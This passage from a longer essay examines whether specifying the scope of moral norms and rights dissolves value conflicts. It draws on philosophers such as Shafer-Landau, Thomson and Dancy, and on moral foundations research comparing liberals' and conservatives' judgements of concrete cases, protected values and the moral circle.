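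Shafer-Landau answers that the exceptions might be few and general, so we could apply them to new cases without judging each case first. For instance, an exception for life-threatening emergencies would cover both the blizzard and a hiker with a snakebite who needs the cabin's telephone. A surprising case might force us to revise the exception, but that is true of every moral theory. General exceptions are worth writing down because one hard decision can settle many later ones.

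Shafer-Landau accepts that specifying a right doesn't remove the need for the hard decision. He says it is the same problem as balancing presumptive rights or deciding when someone may infringe a right. In each case we compare conflicting considerations and reach a verdict. He adds that the rival theories could all reach the same verdicts, because they differ only over how to describe the result.

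Wellman also treats rights as conclusions from a balance of reasons. Oberdiek (2010), in *Specifying Constitutional Rights*, infers from this view that we argue towards rights and never from them. If a right is the conclusion about what people may do, citing it as a reason for that conclusion begs the question. People can still use "the right to privacy" in ordinary arguments as a convenient summary of reasons that usually support the same conclusion.

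These specificationists therefore agree with their critics that the weighing comes first. Infringement theorists have much the same problem. Thomson admits that saying the aggressor's right is "over-ridden" explains nothing if it means only that the victim may kill him. Saying that the victim has a more stringent right would explain something, but only if we could measure stringency without first deciding whether he may kill. Suppose the tank stalls and the aggressor breaks both ankles getting out. The victim may no longer kill him, so on this account the aggressor's right must have weakened during the attack and then recovered. Thomson calls such explanations "marvelously ad hoc" but does not claim to have a better one.

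The philosopher Ariel Zylberman tries to avoid balancing altogether. On his view, which he calls holistic specification, a moral right is absolute within its limits, and only other moral rights can set those limits. We work out what each right covers by making it fit with the rest. Jeremy Waldron's discussion of Nazi speech illustrates the idea. We need not weigh other people's interests against the Nazis' interest in speaking if what they advocate is incompatible with the right they claim.

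This works well when one side's claim undermines itself, but the cabin owner's claim does not. To limit his right, the hiker would need a right to use other people's property to survive, and we would have to know how far that right extends. It covers burning his chairs but not eating him, even if he is the only food available. Zylberman could say that people's rights over their bodies differ in kind from their rights over furniture. That is plausible, but hard to defend without saying that bodies matter more, which looks like weighing again.

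### Keeping some exceptions outside the right

Liberto (2014) proposes a compromise between the two views in *The Moral Specification of Rights*. On her restricted account, an exception is part of a right if and only if the exception has the same justification that rights themselves have within the broader ethical theory.

If people have property rights because they need secure control of some things in order to live, the hiker's exception has the same basis as the owner's right and belongs inside it. But if people have property rights because they have earned or bought things, her need is unrelated to the basis of the owner's right, and she infringes it. Similarly, in Richardson's treatment of the newborn, the clause had to come from an account of what the norm was for. This requirement stops people from treating any exception they like as part of the right. However, two people who disagree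 about the basis of property could still disagree about whether the exception is part of the right, even if they agreed about everything the hiker may do.

In *The Defeasibility of Rights*, Gomez (2024) treats rights as defaults, rules that we follow unless something defeats them. Learning more never cancels a valid conclusion in ordinary deduction, but it can in default logic. If you know that the library opens on Mondays and that today is Monday, you conclude that it is open. If you then learn that today is a public holiday, you withdraw the conclusion. The rule about Mondays is still a good one, and it doesn't need to list the holidays.

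We can treat the cabin the same way. People should stay out of other people's cabins, but in a blizzard this default conflicts with another one about saving lives, which takes priority. The owner's right doesn't need an exception for blizzards or snakebites. Gomez uses American free-speech cases to argue that we can apply a right to new situations this way without adding a long list of exceptions. That seems closer to how people reason than a fully specified right would be. It also fits Richardson's view that norms hold only "generally".

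Someone still has to decide that saving a life takes priority over protecting a cabin, since that priority doesn't follow from the logic. Gomez makes this decision when ranking the defaults, Shafer-Landau when stating the exception, and Feinberg when judging that the infringement was justified. The critics are right that specification does not avoid the decision, but no rival theory avoids it either.

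### Agreement that ends when someone states the exceptions

Specifying a norm can also create disagreements between people. Feinberg notes that most of us would affirm a right to life without hesitation, but he thinks any full statement of it, even the correct one, would divide us into "a hundred quarreling sects" over abortion, capital punishment and similar questions. We would still agree on some detailed judgements, such as that it is always wrong to shoot a normal adult in the back of the head for money to spend on luxuries, but these leave most of the cases people argue about undecided.

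Oberdiek discusses two views of general rights. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought they help people with different ultimate values share a common culture, because people can agree on a right without agreeing on its basis. Andrei Marmor replied that this agreement fails when it matters most, because people deciding where a right ends have to go back to their reasons for having it, and they often discover that they never agreed about those reasons.

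For example, one person may support free expression because open debate helps people find the truth, and another because adults should be free to say what they think. They agree about newspapers and political speeches. They may disagree about speech that contributes nothing to public debate but matters a great deal to the speaker, even though each understands which cases the other has in mind.

In Duncker's moneylending example, describing the loan removed the disagreement. Here, by contrast, the details revealed a boundary dispute that the general wording had hidden. Neither Feinberg nor Marmor measures how often this happens, and their examples are topics that already divide people. Still, the examples show that asking two people to state the scope of a shared norm may increase their disagreement.

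### When something is lost whatever people do

Isaiah Berlin defended value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine values, that they can be incompatible, and that no common measure can always determine which matters more. He thought that a society may be right to give up some liberty for equality, but that it then has less liberty. Williams made much the same point against Dworkin.

Williams also explained why consistent norms might not be enough. In an essay from the 1960s, he wrote that he thought moral conflicts were often more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If I discover that two of my beliefs contradict each other, I give one up, and I have no reason to miss it once I think it is false. But if I can satisfy only one of two desires, I may still regret not satisfying the other. Agamemnon, who in Greek legend sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet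 can sail, might believe he acted for the best and still be unable to sleep.

Specification treats conflicting norms more like conflicting beliefs, since it revises them until they are consistent. If Berlin and Williams are right, a person can work out what to do this way and still suffer a real loss. Their argument therefore counts against the claim that specification removes conflicts within one person's norms, at least if removing a conflict means that nothing of value has to be given up. Richardson could reasonably reply that he promised only a well-supported answer about what to do.

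The argument is a much weaker objection to the claim that disagreements between people dissolve. Ruth and Tom both think you should tell the child that the dog did not suffer. They may both regret lying to a child, but they agree about the case, so they have nothing to argue about. Pluralism matters here only when they rank the values differently. If the values have no common measure, both rankings might be reasonable, and describing the case in more detail would not bring Ruth and Tom to agree. Berlin and Williams give us reason to expect some conflicts of this kind to remain, but not to think that most disagreements are like this.

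### When the conditions have conditions

McDowell argued that no moral code could cover every case. Jonathan Dancy reaches a similar conclusion from how reasons work. He holds a form of moral particularism, which denies that morality depends on principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the main argument for particularism starts from holism about reasons, the idea that a fact can be a reason for an act in one situation, a reason against it in another, and no reason at all in a third.

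The encyclopedia's example is a funny remark. Its humour is usually a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may give you no reason at all, rather than a reason that something else outweighs. Humour may also count only when the audience will appreciate it, and it may count for more when everyone is too gloomy. Comfort can work in the same way. If a lie would comfort your friend, that is a reason to praise her scarf. Falsely telling the man buying your car that it has never been in a crash would comfort him too, but his comfort gives you no reason to do it.

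Dancy's view is a problem for specification because each new clause names a circumstance in which the norm applies, and a further circumstance could change whether that one matters. On his view, no finite list of conditions would settle in advance when a reason counts.

Critics of particularism have pointed out that holism does not prove this. The conditions that determine whether something counts as a reason might themselves follow a rule. Kant, on one reading, thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law. The value of happiness then varies from case to case, but a single principle explains how. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that did hold would be "cosmic accidents". Whether he is right depends on whether moral reasons have an underlying pattern, which is what the two sides already disagree about.

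Some philosophers take a middle position. Mark Lance and Margaret Little think that lying is wrong under normal conditions, but that the rule can lose its point under others, such as in a game where deception is part of the fun. Richard Holton adds an implicit clause, "and that's it", to moral principles, so that an act is wrong if it is a lie and no other principle overrides that fact. Both proposals keep useful principles without requiring a complete list of exceptions, much as Richardson and Gomez do.

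Shafer-Landau argues that specificationists could keep their view even if particularism were true. They would have to replace general rights with an indefinite number of very narrow ones, each giving a named person a claim to a particular thing at a particular time. Infringement theorists couldn't do this, because their view requires rights to be general. But such narrow rights would give little help to anyone deciding what to do, since the next hiker would learn nothing from the rights of the last owner.

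Like pluralism, particularism mainly casts doubt on whether specification can remove conflicts within a set of norms. If Dancy is right, a doctor can make her norms consistent for every case she has thought of, and the conflict may still return with the next patient. Particularism does not show that people disagree with one another, since two particularists with no principles at all could give the same verdict on every case they discussed. It even supports the advice to describe cases fully before comparing verdicts, because any detail might matter. But it also means that Ruth and Tom could never state the whole scope of their norms, so their scopes might differ without either of them knowing.

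### When the dispute is about which word to use

Plunkett and Sundell use the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for a dispute over words that is really about which concept to use. In one of their examples, two people argue over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete, although they agree about everything the horse did. They may disagree about whether an animal deserves the kind of admiration that goes with the word "athlete".

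The quarrel over the cabin may be partly of this kind. If Feinberg and Shafer-Landau followed Chalmers's method and stopped using the words "right", "duty" and "infringe", they would have much less left to argue about. They would agree that the hiker may break in and that the owner's loss matters. Shafer-Landau also grants, at least for the sake of argument, that the hiker should pay.

Yet the choice of words can have political consequences. Oberdiek reviews a book in which the legal scholar Grégoire Webber defines constitutional rights so that they already include their justified limits. No justified law would then conflict with anyone's rights, and people would not have to choose between rights and democracy. But someone whose speech such a law restricts could no longer say that the state had overridden her right for a good reason. She would have to accept that she never had a right to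 speak in this case. Whether that is an improvement depends on what we want people who lose a political argument to be able to say about their rights, which is a question about values.

Metalinguistic negotiation therefore threatens the claim that people's disagreements dissolve once they clarify their terms. Suppose Ruth counts silence as "lying" and Tom doesn't, and their hospital dismisses doctors who lie to patients. Even after they notice that their definitions differ, they have a good reason to argue about the word, because its meaning decides who loses their job. Chalmers's method can uncover this disagreement if they ask whether the hospital should dismiss doctors who keep silent. They will miss it if they only compare definitions and conclude that they never really disagreed.

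The argument gives little reason to doubt that one person's norms can be consistent. A doctor who writes rules only for herself can decide that silence doesn't count as lying, add a separate rule about silence, and follow both. But a hospital's rules apply to both Ruth and Tom, so neither can settle what "lying" means in them just by choosing a definition.

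## Disagreement on abstract principles and agreement on concrete cases

Liberals and conservatives describe their moral principles very differently, but when two political scientists showed them pairs of specific wrongs and asked which was worse, the two sides ranked the wrongs in almost the same order. This is nearly the reverse of what Feinberg expected, which was that people who agree that there is a right to life would disagree once someone stated its exceptions. The study is probably the strongest survey evidence that value conflicts shrink when people judge particular cases, though it doesn't cover the cases people fight about most.

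### Five kinds of moral concern

The political scientists were testing moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues have developed since 2004. According to the theory, people usually judge right and wrong by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. The intuitions come from a few basic kinds of concern, called foundations, that evolution has prepared everyone to have. Upbringing and culture determine how much weight a person gives each foundation.

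The table lists the five foundations and the problem each supposedly evolved to solve. The sample violations come from short scenarios that psychologists later wrote to test the theory. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reprints them with people's average ratings, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

| Foundation | Problem | Sample violation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
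| Care | Protecting the vulnerable, especially children | A boy sets traps to kill stray cats | 3.6 |
| Fairness | Finding partners who cooperate | A professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike | 3.7 |
| Loyalty | Holding a group together against rivals | The US ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are | 2.8 |
| Authority | Keeping a stable hierarchy | A woman sprays graffiti on the courthouse steps | 3.3 |
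| Sanctity | Avoiding disease and contamination | A drunk man offers oral sex to anyone in the bar | 3.4 |

Researchers usually measure the foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items. In half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration such as "whether or not someone did something disgusting" is to their moral judgements. In the other half, they rate their agreement with statements such as "respect for authority is something all children need ...".

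The best-known finding of moral foundations theory comes from *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009). Across four studies, liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives relied on all five foundations more equally. Graham and his colleagues thought this helped explain why the American "culture war" is so hard to settle. If one side cares about sanctity and the other hardly does, describing a case more fully won't resolve their disagreement.

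*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, published in November 2025, found the same pattern in 375 people's answers to the questionnaire. Liberals averaged 3.7 on care and fairness but 1.8 on the other three foundations, while conservatives averaged 3.2 and 2.9. The researchers suggest treating 2.5 as the score at which someone accepts a foundation. By that threshold, conservatives accept both groups of foundations and liberals reject the second.

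### Comparing wrongs in pairs

Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, suspected that the questionnaire exaggerates the difference. One item is about "a lack of respect for authority". Some people might imagine a child being rude to a parent, and others a soldier disobeying an officer. If liberals and conservatives tend to imagine different scenes, they will give different ratings even if they would agree about both. This is a disagreement from mismatched scopes, like Ruth and Tom's over biopsies and scarves.

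They also worried that the questionnaire requires people to report what moves them, although according to the theory, people have no direct access to the causes of their moral intuitions. People may instead name whichever principles best support their politics.

In the first experiment, in February 2022, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,598 people in the UK and 2,375 in the US. Each respondent judged six pairs of vignettes drawn at random from a set of 74, choosing the one that was "more wrong" or answering that the two were about the same. For example, one pair described a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work and a man who punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

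In April 2023, another 2,321 Americans compared pairs of items from the questionnaire itself. Half chose the statement they agreed with more, and half chose the consideration that was more relevant to their moral thinking. Because the researchers used pairs and the same statistical model both times, they could compare the two sets of answers directly.

The model is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to turn the results of many two-way contests into a single scale. It gives every violation a severity score, and the further apart two scores are, the more often people should choose the higher one. With only two possible answers, the formula would be:

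log [ P(A is worse) / P(B is worse) ] = severity of A − severity of B

If A and B have equal scores, people choose each half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, about 73% choose A, and if it is higher by 2, about 88% do. Nobody has to judge all 2,701 possible pairs, because each violation's score depends on its results against many others.

Respondents could also answer "about the same", so Blumenau and Lauderdale used a formula with three outcomes:

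log [ P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k) ] = θₖ + αⱼ − αⱼ′

Y is 1 if a person says violation j is worse, 2 if they say the two are about the same, and 3 if they say violation j′ is worse. The α terms are the severity scores. The two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, determine how often people choose the middle answer. As an invented example, suppose the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5. If the two violations were equally severe, 38% of people would choose each one as worse and 24% would call them about the same. If j's score were higher by 1, 62% would choose j, 20% would call them about the same, and 18% would choose j′.

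Finally, the researchers estimated scores separately for respondents on the left and on the right, and calculated the correlation between the two sets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sides' scores rise and fall together perfectly, while 0 would mean that one side's scores don't help predict the other's. The brackets below give 95% intervals, which probably contain the true values.

| Groups compared | Concrete violations, UK | Concrete violations, US | Abstract items, US |
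|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 [0.89, 0.97] | 0.91 [0.85, 0.95] | 0.37 [−0.02, 0.68] |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 [0.26, 0.89] | 0.82 [0.69, 0.91] | 0.05 [−0.43, 0.54] |

The American intervals for concrete and abstract items don't overlap in either row, so the difference between the two kinds of item is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is much less certain. Strong liberals and strong conservatives might moderately agree about abstract items, or moderately disagree. The British figure for the two extremes is also imprecise, because only about 70 people, 4.5% of the British sample, placed themselves at either extreme.

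How people voted made even less difference than their ideology. On concrete violations, the correlation was 0.95 between Trump and Biden voters and 0.98 between Leave and Remain voters in the Brexit referendum.

Ideology still mattered somewhat. People on the right put more weight on loyalty, by about as much as in the questionnaire, and people on the left put more on care. But both sides, on average, thought violations of care, fairness and sanctity were worse than those of loyalty and authority. The result for sanctity is the most surprising, because liberals tend to say that sanctity hardly matters to them, yet they condemned degrading acts about as severely as conservatives did.

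The moral foundations explained only 31% of the variation in severity among American respondents and 38% among British ones. How bad an act seems therefore depends mostly on the particular act, and we can predict fairly little about how someone will judge it from how they rank "loyalty" and "care" in general.

### How much agreement the correlations show

A high correlation is easier to get when a list contains both very serious and trivial wrongs. Almost everyone puts murder above jaywalking, so adding both to a list would make any two groups look more alike. Blumenau and Lauderdale report that severity scores varied far more among the vignettes than among the questionnaire items. Suppose each side's score is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own that has a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.91 if the shared part has a variance of 10, and 0.37 if it has a variance of 0.59. So the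 same amount of political disagreement could produce both of the American results.

This can't be the whole explanation, because ideology also made less difference to the concrete scores themselves for every foundation except loyalty. But it means 0.91 and 0.37 overstate how much more the two sides agree about cases than about principles.

The correlations also compare averages for whole groups. If half the liberals and half the conservatives thought leaving the dog in the rain was worse, and everyone else thought lying about the days off was worse, the two groups would have identical scores. Yet a liberal and a conservative picked at random would disagree half the time, as would two liberals. Six answers per person are too few to work out anyone's ranking. The experiment is therefore good evidence that politics doesn't divide people much over these acts, but weaker evidence that any two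 people would agree about them.

Two people who rank cases the same way might still reach different verdicts. Two judges could rank fifty offences identically by seriousness, and one might send all fifty offenders to prison while the other sent only the worst five. Many moral disagreements are about where to draw such a line. For instance, people can agree that lying to a patient is worse than lying about a scarf and still disagree about whether either lie is permissible.

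More importantly for Ruth and Tom, the vignettes leave out conflicts between values. The psychologists who wrote them wanted each one to violate a single foundation, so they kept a vignette only if at least 60% of test readers gave the intended foundation as the main reason the act was wrong and fewer than 20% gave any one of the others. This is sensible for measuring the foundations separately, but it excludes cases like that of an employee who must betray her colleagues to report a fraud. It also tends to exclude acts that people understand differently, which are the most likely to cause boundary disputes.

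How people balance competing values seems to matter politically. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024) cites research in which the balance between loyalty and fairness predicted attitudes to whistleblowing, and the balance between purity or liberty and care predicted reluctance to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Most of this research inferred the balance from questionnaire scores, so it may share the questionnaire's faults. The paper also reports its own research, in which people chose directly between foundations and their choices also helped predict political attitudes.

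### Which cases to ask about

The vignettes also exclude overtly political content and references to particular social groups, and none of the fairness vignettes are about race, gender or structural inequality. Most of them are about cheating and free riding, which few people of any party defend. Leaving out social groups also matters, because changing the group named in a questionnaire item can change who agrees with it.

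Blumenau and Lauderdale reply that political cases would have spoiled the test. If they had asked about abortion, they would probably have found a wide gap, but people's views on abortion may come from their party rather than their intuitions. They also argue that if the two sides have such similar intuitions about ordinary wrongs, differences in intuition are too small to have caused political polarisation.

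This answer defends the experiment well, because moral foundations theory claims that intuitions shape politics. It helps less in deciding how often value conflicts disappear when people state the scope of their principles, since a disagreement about abortion that comes from party loyalty is still a disagreement.

An earlier study used more realistic cases by asking about actual public figures. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013) asked 100 experts to assess how 40 influential people had affected each foundation, then had 177 liberal and conservative American professors judge those people. They concluded that the two sides relied on common foundations, though professors are not typical citizens.

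No choice of cases would be neutral. Blumenau and Lauderdale say that their 74 violations are not a representative sample of anything, and they doubt that anyone could define the population such a sample would come from. Ruth and Tom's ten cases had the same problem, and so does the questionnaire. Frimer and colleagues complained that it concentrates on points that liberals and conservatives are known to dispute, such as chastity. The questionnaire may therefore exaggerate disagreement, and the cases may exaggerate agreement.

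Unrepresentative cases can also distort comparisons between foundations. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued in 2015 that researchers' examples of sanctity violations, such as sex with a dead chicken, are weirder than their other examples and differ from them in severity. Jesse Graham replied that they were explaining away real differences in moral judgement. The issue remains open, and *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) describes a new replication designed to separate a foundation's effect from the severity and weirdness of the acts that represent it. Blumenau and Lauderdale accept that the high scores for sanctity in their own study might only mean that the vignettes describe unusually bad violations of it.

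### What moral foundations researchers can say in reply

Graham, Haidt and Nosek anticipated part of the criticism. In 2009 they described the relevance ratings as people's "self-theories about moral judgment", which need not match how they actually judge. They therefore also asked people to judge statements and scenarios, asked how much money they would want to do something taboo, such as kicking a dog in the head, and counted words in sermons. Liberals and conservatives differed in the same way each time. A critic who attributes the whole difference to abstract wording also has to explain the results for taboo acts and sermons.

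The vignettes have produced mixed results. Their creators tested them on 416 Americans aged 18 to 40 and found that conservatives condemned violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more harshly than liberals did, much as one would expect from the questionnaire. Only fairness showed no link with ideology. Blumenau and Lauderdale found no such link for sanctity either, and they attribute the discrepancy mainly to their larger, nationally representative samples and their use of comparisons instead of ratings.

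These results are partly compatible. Conservatives could judge sanctity violations a little more harshly even if both sides ranked the whole list in nearly the same order. If so, the foundations capture a real political difference, but one too small to stop the two sides from understanding each other's moral judgments.

It is also unclear why people agree more about the concrete items. They may have different situations in mind when they rate an abstract item, or they may recite their party's principles when a question is vague. The two experiments can't separate these explanations because nobody asked the respondents what situations they had imagined. The questions also differed, with respondents judging which act was "more wrong" in one experiment and rating relevance or agreement in the other. Researchers could settle much of this by asking people to rate an abstract item, describe the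 scene they had in mind, and then judge one another's scenes.

### People who call a value absolute

Some people hold values that seem to apply without exception. They say, for example, that no benefit could ever justify cutting down an old-growth forest. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, call these protected values, meaning values that their holders refuse to trade for anything else, however small the sacrifice or large the benefit. If two sides in a negotiation hold opposing protected values, no compromise is possible. Baron and Leshner suspected that many people who express such values have not thought of the exceptions, much as someone might agree that all apples are red without thinking of green ones.

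In the first experiment, researchers read 50 students a list of 13 actions, including electing a politician who had made racist comments and dumping a factory's rubbish in a river. On average, the students said 57% of the actions were unacceptable whatever the benefits. When asked to imagine a benefit that would justify the action, they could do so for 53% of these answers, but they changed only about 10% of them.

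One possible reason is that the students had only two answers to choose from. In the second experiment, people could also say, for instance, that an action was generally wrong but had exceptions. Even so, in 38% of cases they said they could not imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable. Careless wording therefore explains some absolute statements, but far from all.

The fourth experiment shows the effect of thinking about cases most clearly. Some of the 63 participants tried to think of exceptions for half of the items. They held absolute views on 48% of these items before the exercise and 34% after it, while the figure for the other items hardly changed, from 46% to 47%. So people relaxed a principle only after looking for an exception to it. All the participants who did this exercise gave 51 absolute answers in total. They thought of an exception to about two-thirds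 of these, and then gave up the absolute view in roughly half of those cases. In the rest, they wrote down an exception but still said that no benefit could ever be great enough.

People were more flexible about small risks. In another experiment, they decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, cause a wild plant to go extinct. Even when they had said that they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or that they wouldn't accept it even then, they approved it 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. They approved it 7.5% of the time when the chance of harm was 1 in 10. Someone who really gave the plant infinite value would refuse the wheat at either level of risk.

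Baron and Leshner infer that people who call a value absolute usually have in mind a violation of a certain size and likelihood, which means the value has a scope they have not stated. The wheat experiment fits this inference well, although the psychologists acknowledge that some participants may have treated 1 in 10 million as zero.

They also asked what happens when two protected values conflict. In the fifth experiment, participants imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. When both programmes involved protected values, participants usually thought it would not be immoral to cut either one to save the other. They thought both cuts would be wrong in only 7% of these conflicts. But in 23% they said that such choices can always be avoided, about twice as often as for ordinary values. Some people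 apparently keep a value absolute by assuming that it will never conflict with another.

These were small experiments, mostly on students, and the instructions openly encouraged people to find exceptions. The results suggest that negotiators should ask about specific cases before accepting that a demand is absolute. Baron and Leshner hope that combining their methods could loosen most protected values, but they did not test the combination.

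They also did not test whether people who give up an absolute rule agree about its exceptions. In the fourth experiment, most exceptions people made to their absolute rules sacrificed something to save more of the same thing, such as some lives to save more lives. Two people who have both given up an absolute rule against clearing forests could still disagree about the exceptions. One might clear a forest only to save a larger one, while the other would also clear it to build a hospital.

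## Whom people take a moral value to cover

Two people can agree that authority deserves respect and still disagree about which authorities deserve it. The psychologist Jeremy Frimer noticed this during a bicycle tour of Cuba, according to Live Science's *Liberals Don't Hate Authority After All*. At dinner with two Brazilian socialists who were visiting sites linked to Che Guevara, he wanted to ask why Guevara's picture was still everywhere after fifty years. The friend translating for him would not ask, because the question would have offended them. Frimer thought this was just like the American culture war, but with left and right reversed.

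Psychologists had repeatedly found that conservatives accept authority more readily than liberals do. Frimer and colleagues asked people to name some authorities and guess their politics, and people mostly thought of authorities as conservative. The researchers then asked about obeying particular authorities. Conservatives were more favourable towards obeying military and police officers, and liberals towards obeying environmentalists and civil rights activists. The two groups felt much the same about obeying a politically neutral authority, such as an office manager.

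The result for office managers suggests that part of the old finding came from mismatched scopes. But liberals and conservatives still disagreed about police officers after the researchers named them. The comparison was also uneven because, as Stewart and Morris (2021) point out in *Moving Morality Beyond the In-Group*, the conservative authorities all had high status. An environmentalist usually can't give anyone orders, so liberals who say that people should obey one may be supporting the cause more than the authority.

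*Sacralizing Liberals and Fair‐Minded Conservatives* (Frimer, Tell and Motyl, 2017) found something similar for sanctity, which liberals tend to say matters little to them. The study asked people to justify their views on same-sex marriage and the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Conservatives mostly opposed same-sex marriage to protect the sanctity of traditional marriage, while liberals supported it on grounds of fairness. On the pipeline, liberals mostly wanted to protect the sanctity of the Earth, while conservatives appealed to fairness, including the rights of companies.

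Neither side used openly sacred language about the pipeline, according to Chicago magazine, so this result depends partly on how the researchers interpreted people's answers. However, UIC's *Moralistic thinking on political left, right not so different* reports that liberals also rated sanctity as more relevant to the pipeline than conservatives did, so liberals do seem to hold sanctity as a value. This doesn't bring the two sides closer on the pipeline, because there was no confusion about which pipeline was in dispute.

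### Naming the group in the question

Voelkel and Brandt (2018) extended Frimer's idea to all five moral foundations in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*. They randomly gave 542 Americans one of four versions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The original version includes the statement "Justice is the most important requirement for a society". The other three each named a group (liberals, conservatives or middle-class people), so people read that justice for that group is "an important requirement".

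The table shows how much each foundation's score changed with each step to the right on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. A positive number means conservatives scored higher. An asterisk marks a number that could easily be due to chance.

| Foundation | No group named | Middle class | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.04* | −0.23 |
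| Loyalty | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.26 | −0.10 |
| Authority | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.32 | −0.06* |
| Sanctity | +0.34 | +0.26 | +0.30 | +0.05* |

Very liberal and very conservative people are six steps apart, so the model predicts that very conservative people score about 1.6 points higher on loyalty than very liberal people when the items name conservatives, and 0.6 points lower when the items name liberals. Those are large differences on a six-point scale. Only care was unaffected, with liberals scoring slightly higher whichever group the items named.

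In the second experiment, 416 people rated how wrong 30 acts were on a five-point scale. In one act, a student says in class that her professor is a fool. Some participants read about a "liberal professor", some about a "conservative professor", and some about a professor with no political label.

| Foundation | No group named | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.03* | +0.16 | −0.08 |
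| Fairness | +0.07 | +0.06* | −0.04* |
| Loyalty | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.04* |
| Authority | +0.16 | +0.20 | −0.05* |
| Sanctity | +0.23 | +0.24 | +0.13 |

Voelkel and Brandt compared two explanations for the gap between liberals and conservatives. If the two sides simply have different values, the gap should stay the same whichever group an item names. If each side only favours its own, the gap should disappear for a neutral group and reverse when the item names its opponents.

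Voelkel and Brandt conclude that liberals and conservatives differ in their values and also favour their own groups. When the items named liberals, most of the conservative lead on loyalty and authority disappeared, but it clearly reversed only for loyalty in the first experiment. In the second, the gap on care reversed depending on which side was harmed, with each side more upset by harm to its own people. Conservatives still scored higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity when the items named the middle class.

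On this view, a gap of almost zero between conservatives and liberals can be misleading. They gave similar ratings to the student who insulted a liberal professor, but perhaps only because conservatives care more about authority and less about liberals, and the two tendencies cancelled out.

The first experiment also tests Frimer's suggestion that people picture conservative authorities when a question names none. If they do, the gap should shrink when the question names the middle class. Voelkel and Brandt found no statistically significant change and inferred that people didn't clearly picture partisan groups. But the gaps on loyalty, authority and sanctity were all smaller for the middle class, by about a third on average, and with roughly 130 people per version, a difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. So Frimer's suggestion may explain part of the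 gap, though probably not most of it.

Some of the rewritten items were also odd, and Voelkel and Brandt acknowledge that the loyalty items may have measured how much people like a group. They chose the acts in the second experiment partly because a group could be added to them naturally. The results for loyalty were similar, except that the gap no longer reversed. Both samples consisted of online workers and leaned liberal.

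Stewart and Morris had 153 students at the University of Birmingham answer the questionnaire twice, once about "my ingroup", meaning any group they belonged to and identified with, and once about an outgroup. If conservatives score higher on loyalty only because the usual questions bring conservative groups to mind, the difference should disappear when liberals can think of liberal groups.

Conservatives still put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity within their own groups, while liberals put more weight on care and fairness towards outgroups. Two other British studies found the same general pattern when the items named British people and immigrants. Only about 24 of the Birmingham students were conservative, so the first result would be weak on its own. But given that result and those for the middle class, the political gap in these values is unlikely to come entirely from people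 picturing different groups.

### How far moral concern extends

The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the idea of a moral circle, which contains everyone and everything whose interests a person takes into account. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies testing whether liberals have a wider circle than conservatives.

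In one study of about 13,000 people, conservatism had a correlation of 0.46 with valuing national security and −0.41 with valuing things like world peace and equality. Politics was only weakly related to love for family and friends. Among 3,364 people, conservatives reported slightly more love for their families (a correlation of 0.065) and slightly less for their friends (−0.065). Politics therefore explained less than half a percent of the variance in how much people said they loved their families.

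The researchers then asked 131 people to divide a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 groups, from their immediate family to "all things in existence". The more conservative people were, the larger the share they gave to humans, with a correlation of 0.32. Participants also clicked on a diagram to show how far their moral circle extended, and liberals tended to click further out. A wide circle still includes everyone near the centre, so clicking further out doesn't mean that liberals preferred distant things to their own families.

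When the number of units is fixed, people can give more to one group only by giving less to another. When 263 other people could hand out as many units as they liked, the correlation between conservatism and the share given to humans fell to 0.14. Liberals and conservatives no longer differed clearly in the total they gave to humans or to nonhumans.

If conservatives left animals out of the moral circle altogether, the two sides would disagree about who counts. But if both sides include animals and differ only in how much to give them when there isn't enough for everyone, they disagree about priority. Concern often seems to fade gradually. In the four studies of *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, Chinese participants felt most concern for family and close friends, then for groups like fellow citizens, then for foreigners, and least for people like murderers. Two people can agree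 on that order and still disagree about how much a foreigner should get.

Governments have fixed budgets, so the study with a limited number of units may be the better guide to politics. Most of Waytz and colleagues' samples contained far more liberals than conservatives. In the study of love for family and friends, 78% were liberal and 12% conservative. But the researchers found the same general pattern in nationally representative American data.

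Disagreement about public spending can change a lot depending on whom the money is for. Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2022), in *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology*, surveyed about 11,000 people in the US, Australia, France, Germany and Sweden. As usual, the left favoured redistribution more than the right did when local tax revenue would fund welfare payments across the country. But when the money would stay in the community that raised it, people on the right were just as likely as people on the left to support redistribution. They were also just as likely to support protecting the environment locally.

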